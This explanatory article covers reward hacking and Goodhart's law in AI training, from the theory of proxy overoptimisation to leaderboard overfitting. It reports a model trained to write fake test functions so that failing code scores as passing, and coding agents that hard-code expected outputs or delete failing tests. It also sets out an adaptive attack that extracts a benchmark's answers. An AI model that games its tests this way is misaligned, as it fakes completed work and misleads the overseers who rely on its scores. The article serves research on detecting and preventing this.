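# How fast AI systems and their developers adapt to measured rewards

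## What adapts to a score, and how its speed is measured

Developers train and compare AI systems using numerical scores, such as the share of software tests a program passes, the rating another model gives an answer, or a system's position on a public leaderboard. Each score stands in for something harder to measure, like whether the program does its job. Once rewards depend on a score, behaviour shifts towards whatever raises it, and the score may stop tracking what it stood for. Economists and social scientists noticed this in monetary policy and public statistics long before anyone trained a language model.

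In a small experiment, *Steering RL Training* (Wong, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on programming puzzles from the website LeetCode. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, and the model earned a reward when that function ran without an error. Wong deliberately left a flaw that let any function named run_tests() in the model's own code replace the real one, and the prompt did not point this out. Before training, the model wrote such a replacement in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 rounds of training it did so in about 93% of them, and in 79% the accompanying solution failed the real tests.

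Some of the fake test functions returned immediately without checking anything, some printed the expected values instead of comparing them, and some covered only the easy examples in the problem statement. The evaluation drew the function's name at random from ten alternatives, so the model had not just memorised one word. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a later version of the work, adds two settings in which the same model exploits its reward, including a medical chat where flattering the user increases the reward.

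This does not establish a general rate. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many variations of reinforcement learning on coding tasks in which models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

The *measured score*, or *reward signal*, is the number that training pushes up. In Wong's case, it is the result of whichever run_tests() ends up running, and the *true objective* is a program that solves the puzzle. A *proxy* is a measured score considered as an imperfect substitute for the true objective. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a proxy misspecified whenever it doesn't rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. A *loophole* is a flaw in a task or grader that lets a wrong answer score as a right one, and *reward hacking* means getting a high score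 through a loophole without doing the intended task.

*Overoptimisation* is the range in which pushing the proxy higher lowers the true objective. A grader's slight bias towards long answers is enough to cause it, without any discrete trick. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak case, in which further optimisation does nothing for the true goal, from a strong case, in which it does harm. Overoptimisation is the strong case. Some of Wong's runs reached it late in training, when responses with only a fake test replaced responses with both a correct solution and a fake test.

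Researchers define reward hacking differently, and the definition affects how soon it is measured to start. Wong applies the term to a single response, while Wang and colleagues apply it to training as a whole, when probability shifts systematically towards outputs that raise the proxy and lower the true reward. A hacked response can therefore appear in the first few minutes of a run, before reward hacking has begun under the broader definition.

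### Where the idea comes from

In the early 1970s central banks, including the Bank of England, began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country picked the monetary aggregate whose past relationship with nominal incomes looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, a British economist and former chief adviser to the Bank, writes in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have explained some of the breakdown, but that it seemed most extreme in exactly those aggregates the authorities had targeted.

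In a paper at a Sydney conference in July 1975, Charles Goodhart said that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as the first to refer to Goodhart's law. He intended the remark as a joke, and says he based it on only limited observation.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell published a similar law in 1976, about social indicators such as crime rates and school test results. Under this law, the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think Campbell arguably has precedence over Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote, "When a measure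 becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audit in British universities. McIntyre (2000) traces the idea to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

None of these formulations specifies a rate. Goodhart's own case suggests a gap of a few years between adopting a target and the collapse, but that is one episode in a very turbulent economy.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms of Goodhart's law. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for the highest scores also selects for error in the score, as when a basketball team drafts players by height alone (an example from *Embedded Agency*, 2019). In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the score into a range where it no longer tracks the goal, as when a wind gauge becomes unreliable in a storm beyond its design limits. In causal Goodhart, whoever relies on the measure intervenes in a way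 that breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades without improving what they have learned. In adversarial Goodhart, someone else with different goals manipulates the measure, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

Wong's fake tests are the same kind of failure as the cobras, because the experimenter offered a reward and the model changed something that the reward scheme treated as fixed. The mechanisms also suggest that failures appear at different times. Regressional error is present from the first act of selection, whereas extremal failure appears only after the score has risen some way. *Embedded Agency* calls extremal failure the harder of the two to anticipate because the change is abrupt.

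### One training step

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, a probability distribution over the outputs it might give to each prompt. In each *training step*, the current policy produces several attempts, called *rollouts*, at each problem in a batch. A grader scores every rollout, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each of Wong's steps had 16 rollouts for each of 16 problems, or 256 in all.

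Wong used *GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation), a common method that scores each rollout relative to the others on the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and, in the version Wong used, divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets the direction and strength of the update.

The reward in this experiment was 0.5 for correct formatting plus 3.0 for passing the tests. If a puzzle is too hard for the model and all 16 rollouts are correctly formatted but wrong, each scores 0.5, every advantage is zero, and the puzzle contributes nothing to the update. If one of the 16 instead contains a fake run_tests(), it scores 3.5. The group average is then 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.75, so the fake gets an advantage of 3.75 and each of the other fifteen gets −0.25. This pushes the model strongly towards writing fake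 tests. The numbers would be the same if that rollout had solved the puzzle honestly.

So a lot depends on how often such rollouts occur at the start. If the starting rate of 0.09% held during training, a batch of 256 would contain one about every four or five steps.

Steps count updates. For the distance a policy has moved, researchers use the *KL divergence* from its starting point. Draw many outputs y from the trained policy π, and for each one compare its probability now with its probability under the starting policy π₀:

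KL = average of ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The divergence is measured in nats. Zero means no change, and at one nat the trained policy's outputs are, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times as likely as they were at the start. Standard training on human feedback, as Wang and colleagues describe it, maximises the reward minus a multiple of this divergence, which discourages large changes to the policy.

### Three processes and their clocks

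Training changes the model's weights, and the speed of adaptation is naturally measured in steps or KL divergence. Studies of planted loopholes usually report an *onset*, the step at which reward hacking passes a threshold that varies between researchers. Wong, for example, counts a run as having hacked once hacked rollouts outnumber correct ones within a step, which took about 80 to 100 steps.

A model can also change its approach within one task while its weights stay fixed. A coding agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, tries a repair, runs the tests again, and may eventually change the tests instead of the code. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from UC San Diego, describes coding agents that hard-code the outputs a test expects or rewrite a test suite to remove failing tests. This kind of adaptation takes minutes or hours, and it can also be measured in attempts. The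 time alone is hard to interpret, because an agent that starts editing tests after ten minutes may have learned to do so over thousands of earlier training steps.

Developers also adapt to scores. Scores inform how they choose training data, write and repair graders, and decide what to release and when. Developers also try several variants of a model and keep the one that scores best. The speed of this adaptation is measured in leaderboard submissions, months or releases. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when it no longer separates the best models from one another. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which can raise a score even if nobody meant to cheat. Goodhart noticed something similar among officials. He writes that authorities that set a target want to show that they have met it, and may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation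 in order to claim success.

These measures of speed can't be converted into one another, and even the units used within training are hard to compare between runs. Batch size and learning rate determine how much happens in a step, so a hundred steps in one run aren't equivalent to a hundred in another. KL divergence removes part of this problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that it gives clean trends as long as the method of optimisation stays the same. They also compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which the weights never change. The model writes n answers and a grader keeps the one with the highest score. Going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 raises the KL divergence only from about 6 nats to about 10. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the answers and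 to make them worse.

Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how much different methods optimise a policy. KL can grow a lot through changes that have no effect on the reward, and a tiny, well-targeted change can greatly alter the policy's behaviour.

Clock time isn't a reliable way to compare speeds across studies either. Wong's 200 steps took about three hours on four H200 processors, and more hardware would shorten that time without changing what the model learns per step. How long an agent takes depends on how long the tests take to run. A release date depends on budgets and competitors, and an unknown number of training runs come before it. It makes sense to ask whether a larger model or a stricter grader changes when exploitation begins within one set-up, but not whether exploitation that appears after a hundred steps in one study is faster than a benchmark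 that stops being useful after a year in another.

The processes are also nested, since a researcher's choices can affect how fast a model adapts during training. Wong removed the puzzles that the model already solved every time, and reports that the remaining set had to be difficult enough to induce reward hacking within a reasonable number of steps. When a developer fixes a loophole mid-project, the measurement of how fast the model learns to exploit it ends, and a new one may start for the next loophole.

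### Why a rising score is not enough

The average reward in Wong's experiment rises over training, but that rise alone doesn't show whether the model is learning to program or to cheat. An honest solution and a fake test each earn 3.5 points, so either kind of learning can produce the same curve.

Less blatant proxies have the same problem. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, where the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. The share of any proxy gain that is real is then the variance of true quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, half of the gain is real. Nobody can calculate that share from the proxy alone, because it shows only the sum of quality and noise.

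Separating real improvement from exploitation requires information from outside the score. One source is a hidden second measure, applied to the same outputs but kept out of the reward. Wong ran every solution against LeetCode's full set of tests. Gao and colleagues used a *gold reward model*, a large model that stands in for human judges, and trained smaller proxy models on its judgments. The weakness of this method is that the hidden measure is also a proxy, as the gold reward model is for human judgment.

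A fresh test measures whether the gain carries over to new problems of the same kind, or to the same task with the loophole closed. *Score inflation* is the part of the gain that doesn't carry over. Wong held back 113 puzzles for such a test. Before any training, the model solved about 20% of the training puzzles but only about 12% of the held-back ones. A gap between the two scores can therefore easily mislead, and the informative comparison is between how much each score changed. A fresh test also stops being fresh once developers start using it to choose models.

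The remaining option is to audit how the score came about by reading the code or the transcript. In Wong's set-up, this can be as simple as checking whether a solution defines its own test function. Most tasks have no such simple check, and the auditor is then often another model, which makes its own errors. A judge built on Claude Haiku 4.5 identified reward hacks with 67% accuracy on held-out examples but only about 50% during the training runs.

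A hidden measure and an audit can also give different results when both work perfectly. In Wong's evaluation, 14% of responses contained both a correct solution and a fake test. These responses pass the hidden tests but fail the audit, so the measured exploitation rate is 79% using the hidden tests and 93% using the audit.

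## What theory predicts about the speed

A theoretical model can predict how fast behaviour adapts to a score if it specifies what the score measures and who reacts to it. The predictions depend heavily on the model's assumptions, and range from a steady lag between the score and the true objective to an exploit that stays almost invisible for most of a run and then takes over.

### Selecting on a noisy score

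In the simple case of independent, normally distributed noise, the grader reports X + Z, where X is an answer's true quality and Z the error. Let both average zero, and write the share of a proxy gain that is real as

λ = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The covariance of X with the proxy X + Z is Var(X), and λ times the variance of the proxy is also Var(X). The leftover quantity X − λ(X + Z) therefore has zero covariance with the proxy. For normal variables this means independence, so the leftover averages zero whatever the proxy score is, and

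E[X | proxy = u] = λu

If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, λ is 0.8, and answers that score 3 have an average quality of 2.4. Gao and colleagues show that nearly the same formula holds for any distribution of errors if the errors stay within a small enough range.

How fast this plays out depends on how quickly selection raises the proxy. In best-of-n sampling, let σ be the standard deviation of the proxy scores and M the highest of n scores. For any positive t, e^(tM) is at most the sum of e^(tu) over all n scores u, and that sum has an expected value of n·e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n)/σ, so

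E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln n)

The true average approaches this bound slowly as n grows. For 1,000 draws the bound is 3.7σ and the actual average is 3.2σ.

The KL divergence also has an exact formula. Rank all possible answers by proxy score from 0 to 1, with no ties. Choosing the best of n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank v by n·v^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the chosen answers, or ln n + (n − 1) times the average of ln v. The highest of n random ranks has an average ln v of −1/n, which gives

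KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With equal variances of 1 for quality and error, the model predicts the following average gains.

| Answers drawn | KL (nats) | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

Adaptation to a noisy score is fast at first and then slows sharply. Sixteen draws produce a true gain of 1.2, while going from 1,000 to 60,000 draws adds only about 0.7.

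*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that when rewards are normally distributed, no policy within a KL budget of K can gain more than σ√(2K), whether it comes from best-of-n or another method. Best-of-1,000 uses 5.9 nats, which gives a limit of 3.4σ, and it comes close to that limit.

The paper also derives a limit from the data used to train the proxy. If the proxy was trained on M pairwise comparisons and a fraction q of possible responses are relevant to a given prompt, the true gain can't exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2qM)), whatever the KL budget. When qM = 1,000, this limit matches a budget of 7.6 nats, and doubling the data raises that budget by only about 0.7 nats. Optimising past that point can't produce more true gain, though the bound alone doesn't imply a loss.

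### When the true objective falls

If the proxy's errors are normally distributed and independent of true quality, true quality rises by a fixed fraction of the proxy gain, however strong the selection. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score eventually fell, so they conclude that either the errors had a different distribution or another mechanism was involved.

Errors in the proxy score may have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion answers. If the policy changes so that such errors occur in 1% of answers, the average score rises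 by about 15, because errors above 1,000 average 1,500. The KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. If the error were normal with the same variance, the σ√(2K) limit implies that the same rise would require at least 150 nats.

The true objective barely changes in this example, since 99% of answers are as good as before and the rest score highly only because of error in the proxy. Kwa and colleagues also analyse keeping only answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true quality of the remaining answers returns to the starting average. True quality can therefore improve and then lose the whole improvement, but with independent errors it does not end up below where it started.

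Their theorem proves only that such policies exist. They think training is more likely to increase both the proxy score and the KL divergence, which could still raise true quality. The two open reward models they examined appeared to have light tails. They searched for text that one of these models would score extremely highly, but using the best text they found in 1% of answers would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. A pass/fail reward has a maximum, so heavy tails can't explain exploits like Wong's fake tests.

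Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline in Gao's experiments happened because the grader's errors depended on answer quality. A grader can be right on average at every level of quality and still fail when it is used to select the highest-scoring answers. In one of their examples, quality has a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the average get errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers get perfectly accurate scores. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre answers with large positive errors. Even under extreme selection, the average quality of the selected answers stays within one standard deviation above the mean, whereas with independent light-tailed errors it would rise without limit as selection became stronger.

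Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric explanation that doesn't require random error. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. In a finite environment, the achievable combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and any reward function corresponds to a direction through it. The directions for the proxy and the true reward are separated by an angle θ.

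Suppose the proxy points north and the true reward points 60 degrees east of north. Training starts inside the solid and moves north, and each unit of movement raises the true reward by cos 60°, or 0.5. When the policy reaches a face that blocks further movement north, the fastest way to keep raising the proxy is to slide along the face. If the face runs north-west, each unit of movement still raises the proxy by 0.71 but lowers the true reward by 0.26. The true reward therefore switches abruptly from rising to falling when the path changes direction.

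This account implies that training should stop once the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. In the example, the threshold is sin 60°, or 0.87, and the gain along the face is 0.71, so training stops at the face. With an angle of 30°, the threshold would be 0.5 and training would rightly continue, because the true reward would still be rising.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small simulated environments, such as grids and decision trees, and found that true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. Their rule prevented every such fall but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also requires an upper bound on θ and a measurement of how often a policy takes each action in each state. In a large environment, that measurement takes a lot of computation and is noisy.

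A developer could safely optimise a proxy without limit if no change of policy could raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call such a proxy *unhackable* in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but earns half the true reward. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either always or never cleans each room.

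Once the robot can act at random, that proxy fails as well. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 on both rewards, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if all randomised policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Language models sample their outputs, so they are randomised policies. The theorem shows that for any other proxy, some change in policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one, but it does not show whether training finds that change or how long that takes.

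### How a rare exploit spreads

Random noise produces many small differences between answers, but an answer either uses an exploit or doesn't. The following simplified calculation, which is not a published result, shows how an exploit's starting frequency affects the time it takes to spread.

Let x be the share of rollouts that use the exploit, starting at p. The exploit always earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Training adjusts a single number, the log-odds ln(x/(1 − x)), which is the same for all prompts. Updates are small, and there is no KL penalty. The log-odds then rise at a rate that depends on the training method:

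- plain policy gradient: x(1 − x)
- rewards divided by their standard deviation: √(x(1 − x))
- natural gradient: 1

The plain gradient is slow at the start because training can reinforce only what the policy samples, and it rarely samples the exploit. GRPO divides the update by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(x(1 − x)) if the policy samples the exploit with probability x. This is small when the exploit is rare, so dividing by it enlarges the update. A natural gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the outputs, which cancels the effect of rarity completely. The exploit then spreads as a fitter type does in a population, which biologists describe with replicator dynamics.

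Integration gives the time to go from a fraction p of rollouts to half of them. This time is ln((1 − p)/p) for the natural gradient, 2(1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)) with normalised rewards, and 1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p) for the plain gradient. The table gives approximations for small p next to the exact values.

| Method | Time to half, small p | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
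| Natural gradient (replicator) | ln(1/p) | 4.6 | 9.2 | 2 |
| Normalised rewards, very large groups | 2/√p | 20 | 200 | 10 |
| Normalised rewards, groups of 16 | 1/(3.9p) | 33 | 2,600 | 80 |
| Plain policy gradient | 1/p | 108 | 10,017 | 93 |

The learning rate sets the unit of time and differs between methods, so only ratios of times can be compared across them. Making an exploit a hundred times rarer doubles the time under one method and multiplies it by 93 under another.

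The 2/√p result assumes that every group contains the exploit in its true proportion, and the row for groups of 16 shows how much the result depends on that assumption. At p = 0.0001, only about one in 625 groups of 16 contains an exploit. The other groups have identical rewards and contribute nothing to the update. While the exploit is rare, the average update therefore raises the log-odds about 3.9 times as fast as the plain gradient does. Because this factor is constant, GRPO with small groups is nearly as sensitive to the starting frequency as the plain method.

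Under every method, a rare exploit is hard to notice for much of the time before it takes over. If it starts at 0.01% of rollouts, it stays below 1% for half of that time with the natural gradient, 90% with normalised rewards in very large groups, and about 99% in the other two cases. Someone who reads a few dozen rollouts per step would probably see no sign of the exploit for most of the run and then see it take over suddenly, even though the training rule never changed.

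The formulas also use averages, while a real run has to sample the exploit before it can reinforce it. With N rollouts per step, the expected wait is about 1/(Np) steps. For N = 256, that is about 39 steps at p = 0.0001 and less than one at p = 0.01. For very large groups, this wait adds to the time in the table, but the figures for groups of 16 already include it because they count the groups without an exploit. At p = 0.0001, one run in ten would go 90 steps without an exploit, so otherwise identical runs can differ by dozens of steps.

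The model learns an exploit more slowly when honest solutions also succeed. In a group of 16 rollouts, a single exploit has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only success, 0.97 if seven honest solutions also succeed, and 0.25 if only one rollout fails. If every rollout succeeds, the advantage is zero and the exploit isn't reinforced.

On a single puzzle, honest success could stop the exploit from taking over, because replicator dynamics preserve the ratio between two behaviours that earn the same reward. If 20% of rollouts solve the puzzle and 0.01% exploit the grader, both become more common as failures disappear, and the exploit ends up at 0.05% of rollouts. The exploit still took over in Wong's experiment, probably because the same fake test function works on every puzzle, while an honest solution works on only one.

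The calculation can allow for this by letting the exploit spread across all puzzles while honest solutions stay at a fixed share s of the remaining rollouts. The exploit's average lead over other behaviour is then 1 − s, and the replicator time becomes ln(1/p)/(1 − s). For p = 0.0001, this time is 9.2 with no honest success, 11.5 at s = 0.2 and 92 at s = 0.9. Exploitation therefore spreads faster on hard problems, where s is low, even if the loophole is no easier to find.

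Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built a fuller model of this kind in *SimHack*. For each training prompt, their simulator stores the probability of a correct solution, a hack or some other outcome. It draws rollouts from these probabilities, weights each one by its reward relative to its group, and shifts the probabilities for all prompts. It uses a few real training runs to estimate how strongly each prompt affects the others. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the step at which half of a 4-billion-parameter model's rollouts would be hacks, under eight training recipes.

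The simulator's predicted median onset differed from the observed median by 11.3% on average. Estimates from a sample of five real runs per recipe had a larger error, 23.5%, because onset varied widely between runs of the same recipe. One of the eight recipes has zero error for both methods, possibly because none of its runs reached the threshold and the scoring assigns such runs the final step. Excluding that recipe, the simulator's error is about 13%. The simulator was also fitted on the same prompts and the same kind of loophole, so its accuracy here is little evidence of how well it would predict onset for a new loophole.

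Deng and colleagues found that the initial hacking rate alone did not determine the onset of hacking, which fits the simple calculation, where honest success and luck also matter. The onset came earlier with larger groups, as the calculation also predicts. It also came earlier when training started with easy problems than with many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that the hard problems left for later offer too few honest successes to compete with the hacks.

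### Wearing out a test set

Developers can adapt to a benchmark without training on its questions, by using its scores to decide what to try next. On a test with n = 10,000 yes-or-no questions, a system that guesses at random has a true accuracy of 50%, and chance moves its measured score by about half a percentage point. If someone prepares k such systems in advance and reports the best score, the amount by which that score exceeds the true accuracy grows as √(ln k / n), for the same reason as in best-of-n sampling. The best of 1,000 guessers scores about 51.6%.

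The error grows much faster if the scores influence the next submission. An attacker can submit 1,000 random answer sheets, reverse every answer on the sheets that score below 50%, and submit the majority vote of all the sheets on each question. After the reversals, each sheet is right on a given question with a probability of about 0.5 + 0.4/√n. That edge is tiny, but it adds up over k sheets, while the random scatter in the vote grows only as √k. The final score is approximately

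0.5 + 0.32 √(k/n)

With 1,000 submissions, the majority vote scores 60% on the test but only 50% on new questions. With 10,000, it would score about 79% on the test. The attack only needs to know whether each submission beat 50%, and it uses the scores only to build the last submission.

These figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. Developers submit working systems and rarely try to extract the answer key. Similar systems also tend to make the same mistakes, so each new score reveals less. In the model, the number of submissions matters relative to the size of the test. A thousand adaptive submissions could ruin a test of a few hundred questions but leave one with ten million almost intact.

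The organisers can slow this down by releasing less information. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed that adding carefully chosen noise to the answers lets analysts ask many more adaptive questions of the same data. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard that publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. This defeats the majority vote, because almost all the random sheets get the same reply.

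The Ladder is designed to give an accurate score only for the best submission, whereas an ordinary leaderboard is meant to score them all. It is also vulnerable to anyone who uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that, with A accounts, keeping the error within ε takes about A/ε³ test items, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the test size is fixed, eight times as many accounts roughly double the error.

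### When the rule-setter adapts too

People also repair graders and replace benchmarks. Research on strategic classification studies decision rules, such as credit scores, whose subjects can change how they appear. It usually assumes that a decision-maker publishes a rule and everyone responds immediately. Zrnic and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that who effectively moves first depends on how often each side updates. A decision-maker who rarely revises the rule leads, and has to choose one that works after the subjects have adapted. If the decision-maker revises the rule much faster than the subjects adapt, the subjects lead, because the rule has already adjusted by the time they learn whether a change helped them.

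A made-up example shows how much the order can matter. Applicants put effort e into inflating some feature, and the rule gives that feature a weight w. Their payoff is w·e − e²/2, the benefit minus the burden of the effort. Inflation makes the feature less informative, so the best weight for a given e is 1 − e. The rule-setter's loss is (w − (1 − e))² + e², where the second term is the harm done by the inflation itself.

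If the rule-setter leads, applicants choose inflation e equal to the weight w. The rule-setter anticipates this and chooses w = 0.4, which gives it a loss of 0.20 and the applicants a payoff of 0.08. If the rule-setter follows, it always sets w = 1 − e, and the applicants learn that more inflation lowers the weight. They settle on e = 1/3, and the weight rises to 2/3. Both sides do better, because the rule-setter's loss falls to 0.11 and the applicants' payoff rises to 0.17.

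Zrnic and colleagues find that such a reversal can help both sides in standard learning problems, and prove in a logistic regression example that the applicants are never worse off when they lead. The result requires the applicants to act as a single player with a shared interest. One applicant among thousands has no reason to hold back, since their effort hardly affects the rule.

In reinforcement learning, the model updates at every step while the grader often stays the same for the whole run, which makes the developer the leader. Repairing the grader faster would not automatically produce the better outcome in the example, because GRPO assigns credit based on a rollout's current reward, not on how the rollout might change the next version of the grader. The policy would therefore adapt to each version in turn.

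More frequent repairs can still help if they come before an exploit has spread. In Wong's runs, hacks took 80 to 100 steps to overtake correct solutions. A review every 200 steps would have come too late, but a review every 20 would have left time to close the loophole, provided the reviewers read enough rollouts to find the exploit while it was still rare.

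## Experiments that measure the true objective alongside the score

To find when answers stop improving as the score rises, researchers have to measure true quality at many stages of optimisation. Human ratings are too expensive for this, because the differences are often small and each estimate needs many labels. Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a gold reward model, and several later experiments copy their design.

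Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project that trained language models on human feedback. The researchers gave it pairs of answers to the same prompt and recorded the answer it scored higher as preferred. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons and used 90,000 to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

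The gold model had also supplied the labels, so any gap between the two scores came from what the proxy had failed to learn rather than from mistakes by human raters.

### The shape of the curve

With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score with two short formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain over the starting policy:

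- best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The a·d term is the growth with √KL that theory predicts for selection on a noisy score. The b term lowers the gold score, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to extremal Goodhart, because the policy's answers move away from the kind the proxy was trained on.

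The gold score peaks where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is a − 2bd, which gives

d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b)

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·ln d − b, which gives

d = exp(a/b − 1), with a gain of b·exp(a/b − 1)

The paper plots the fitted coefficients but doesn't list them, so these numbers are only illustrative. If a = 0.8 and b = 0.16 for best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The gain there is 1.0 standard deviation of the gold score. Choosing from only 16 answers gives a gain of 0.79, and choosing from 60,000 still gives 0.93. The gain would fall to zero at 25 nats, or about 200 billion answers.

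For reinforcement learning with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 20 nats with a gain of 0.90. The position of this peak depends exponentially on a/b, so it is very sensitive to the quality of the proxy. Reducing b by a fifth moves the peak to 70 nats, whereas the same reduction in the best-of-n example moves it only from 6.25 nats to 9.8.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt. The formula then predicted the new gold scores well when they ran the experiment with up to 60,000 answers. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve to the early part of each run and extrapolated to the rest. This is weaker evidence because they had already seen the full runs when they chose the formula.

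"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports failing to find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which rose further at high KL divergence than the paper's fits predicted. This is a difficulty for developers, who normally see only the proxy score.

The smooth curve also appears only in averages over many prompts. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The highest-scoring of ten answers under a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a muddled description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Someone who checks a few prompts by hand could easily miss the peak in the average curve.

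### What moves the peak

The gold score began to decline later with larger proxies. In reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient *a* fit proxies of every size, while *b* fell smoothly as proxy size increased, so the gold score peaked higher as well as later.

More training data for the proxy also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons substantially improved the gold score, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. The proxies therefore needed more information about preferences, which repeating the same comparisons couldn't provide.

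Policy size mattered much less than Gao and colleagues expected. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance for both. The gap between the proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger policy performed better at the start and gained less from optimisation, but it didn't exploit the proxy any faster. It moved a shorter KL distance in the same number of steps. They compared only two sizes, though, and both models are small by current standards.

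Gao and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty to the reward. At a given KL, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the run early. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

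### From KL to training steps

The formulas are in terms of KL, not training steps. In these experiments, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no KL penalty, so the distance d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

Combining this with the reinforcement learning formula gives a prediction that doesn't depend on a or b. If a run lasts r times as long as it takes to reach the peak, its gain is r(1 − ln r) times the peak gain.

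| Length of run, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 89% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 0% |

Stopping at half the ideal time loses 15% of the gain, while training for twice the ideal time loses 39%. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore prefer stopping too early to stopping too late. The calculation doesn't give the number of steps needed to reach the peak, which depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the proxy. Gao and colleagues also note that their formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

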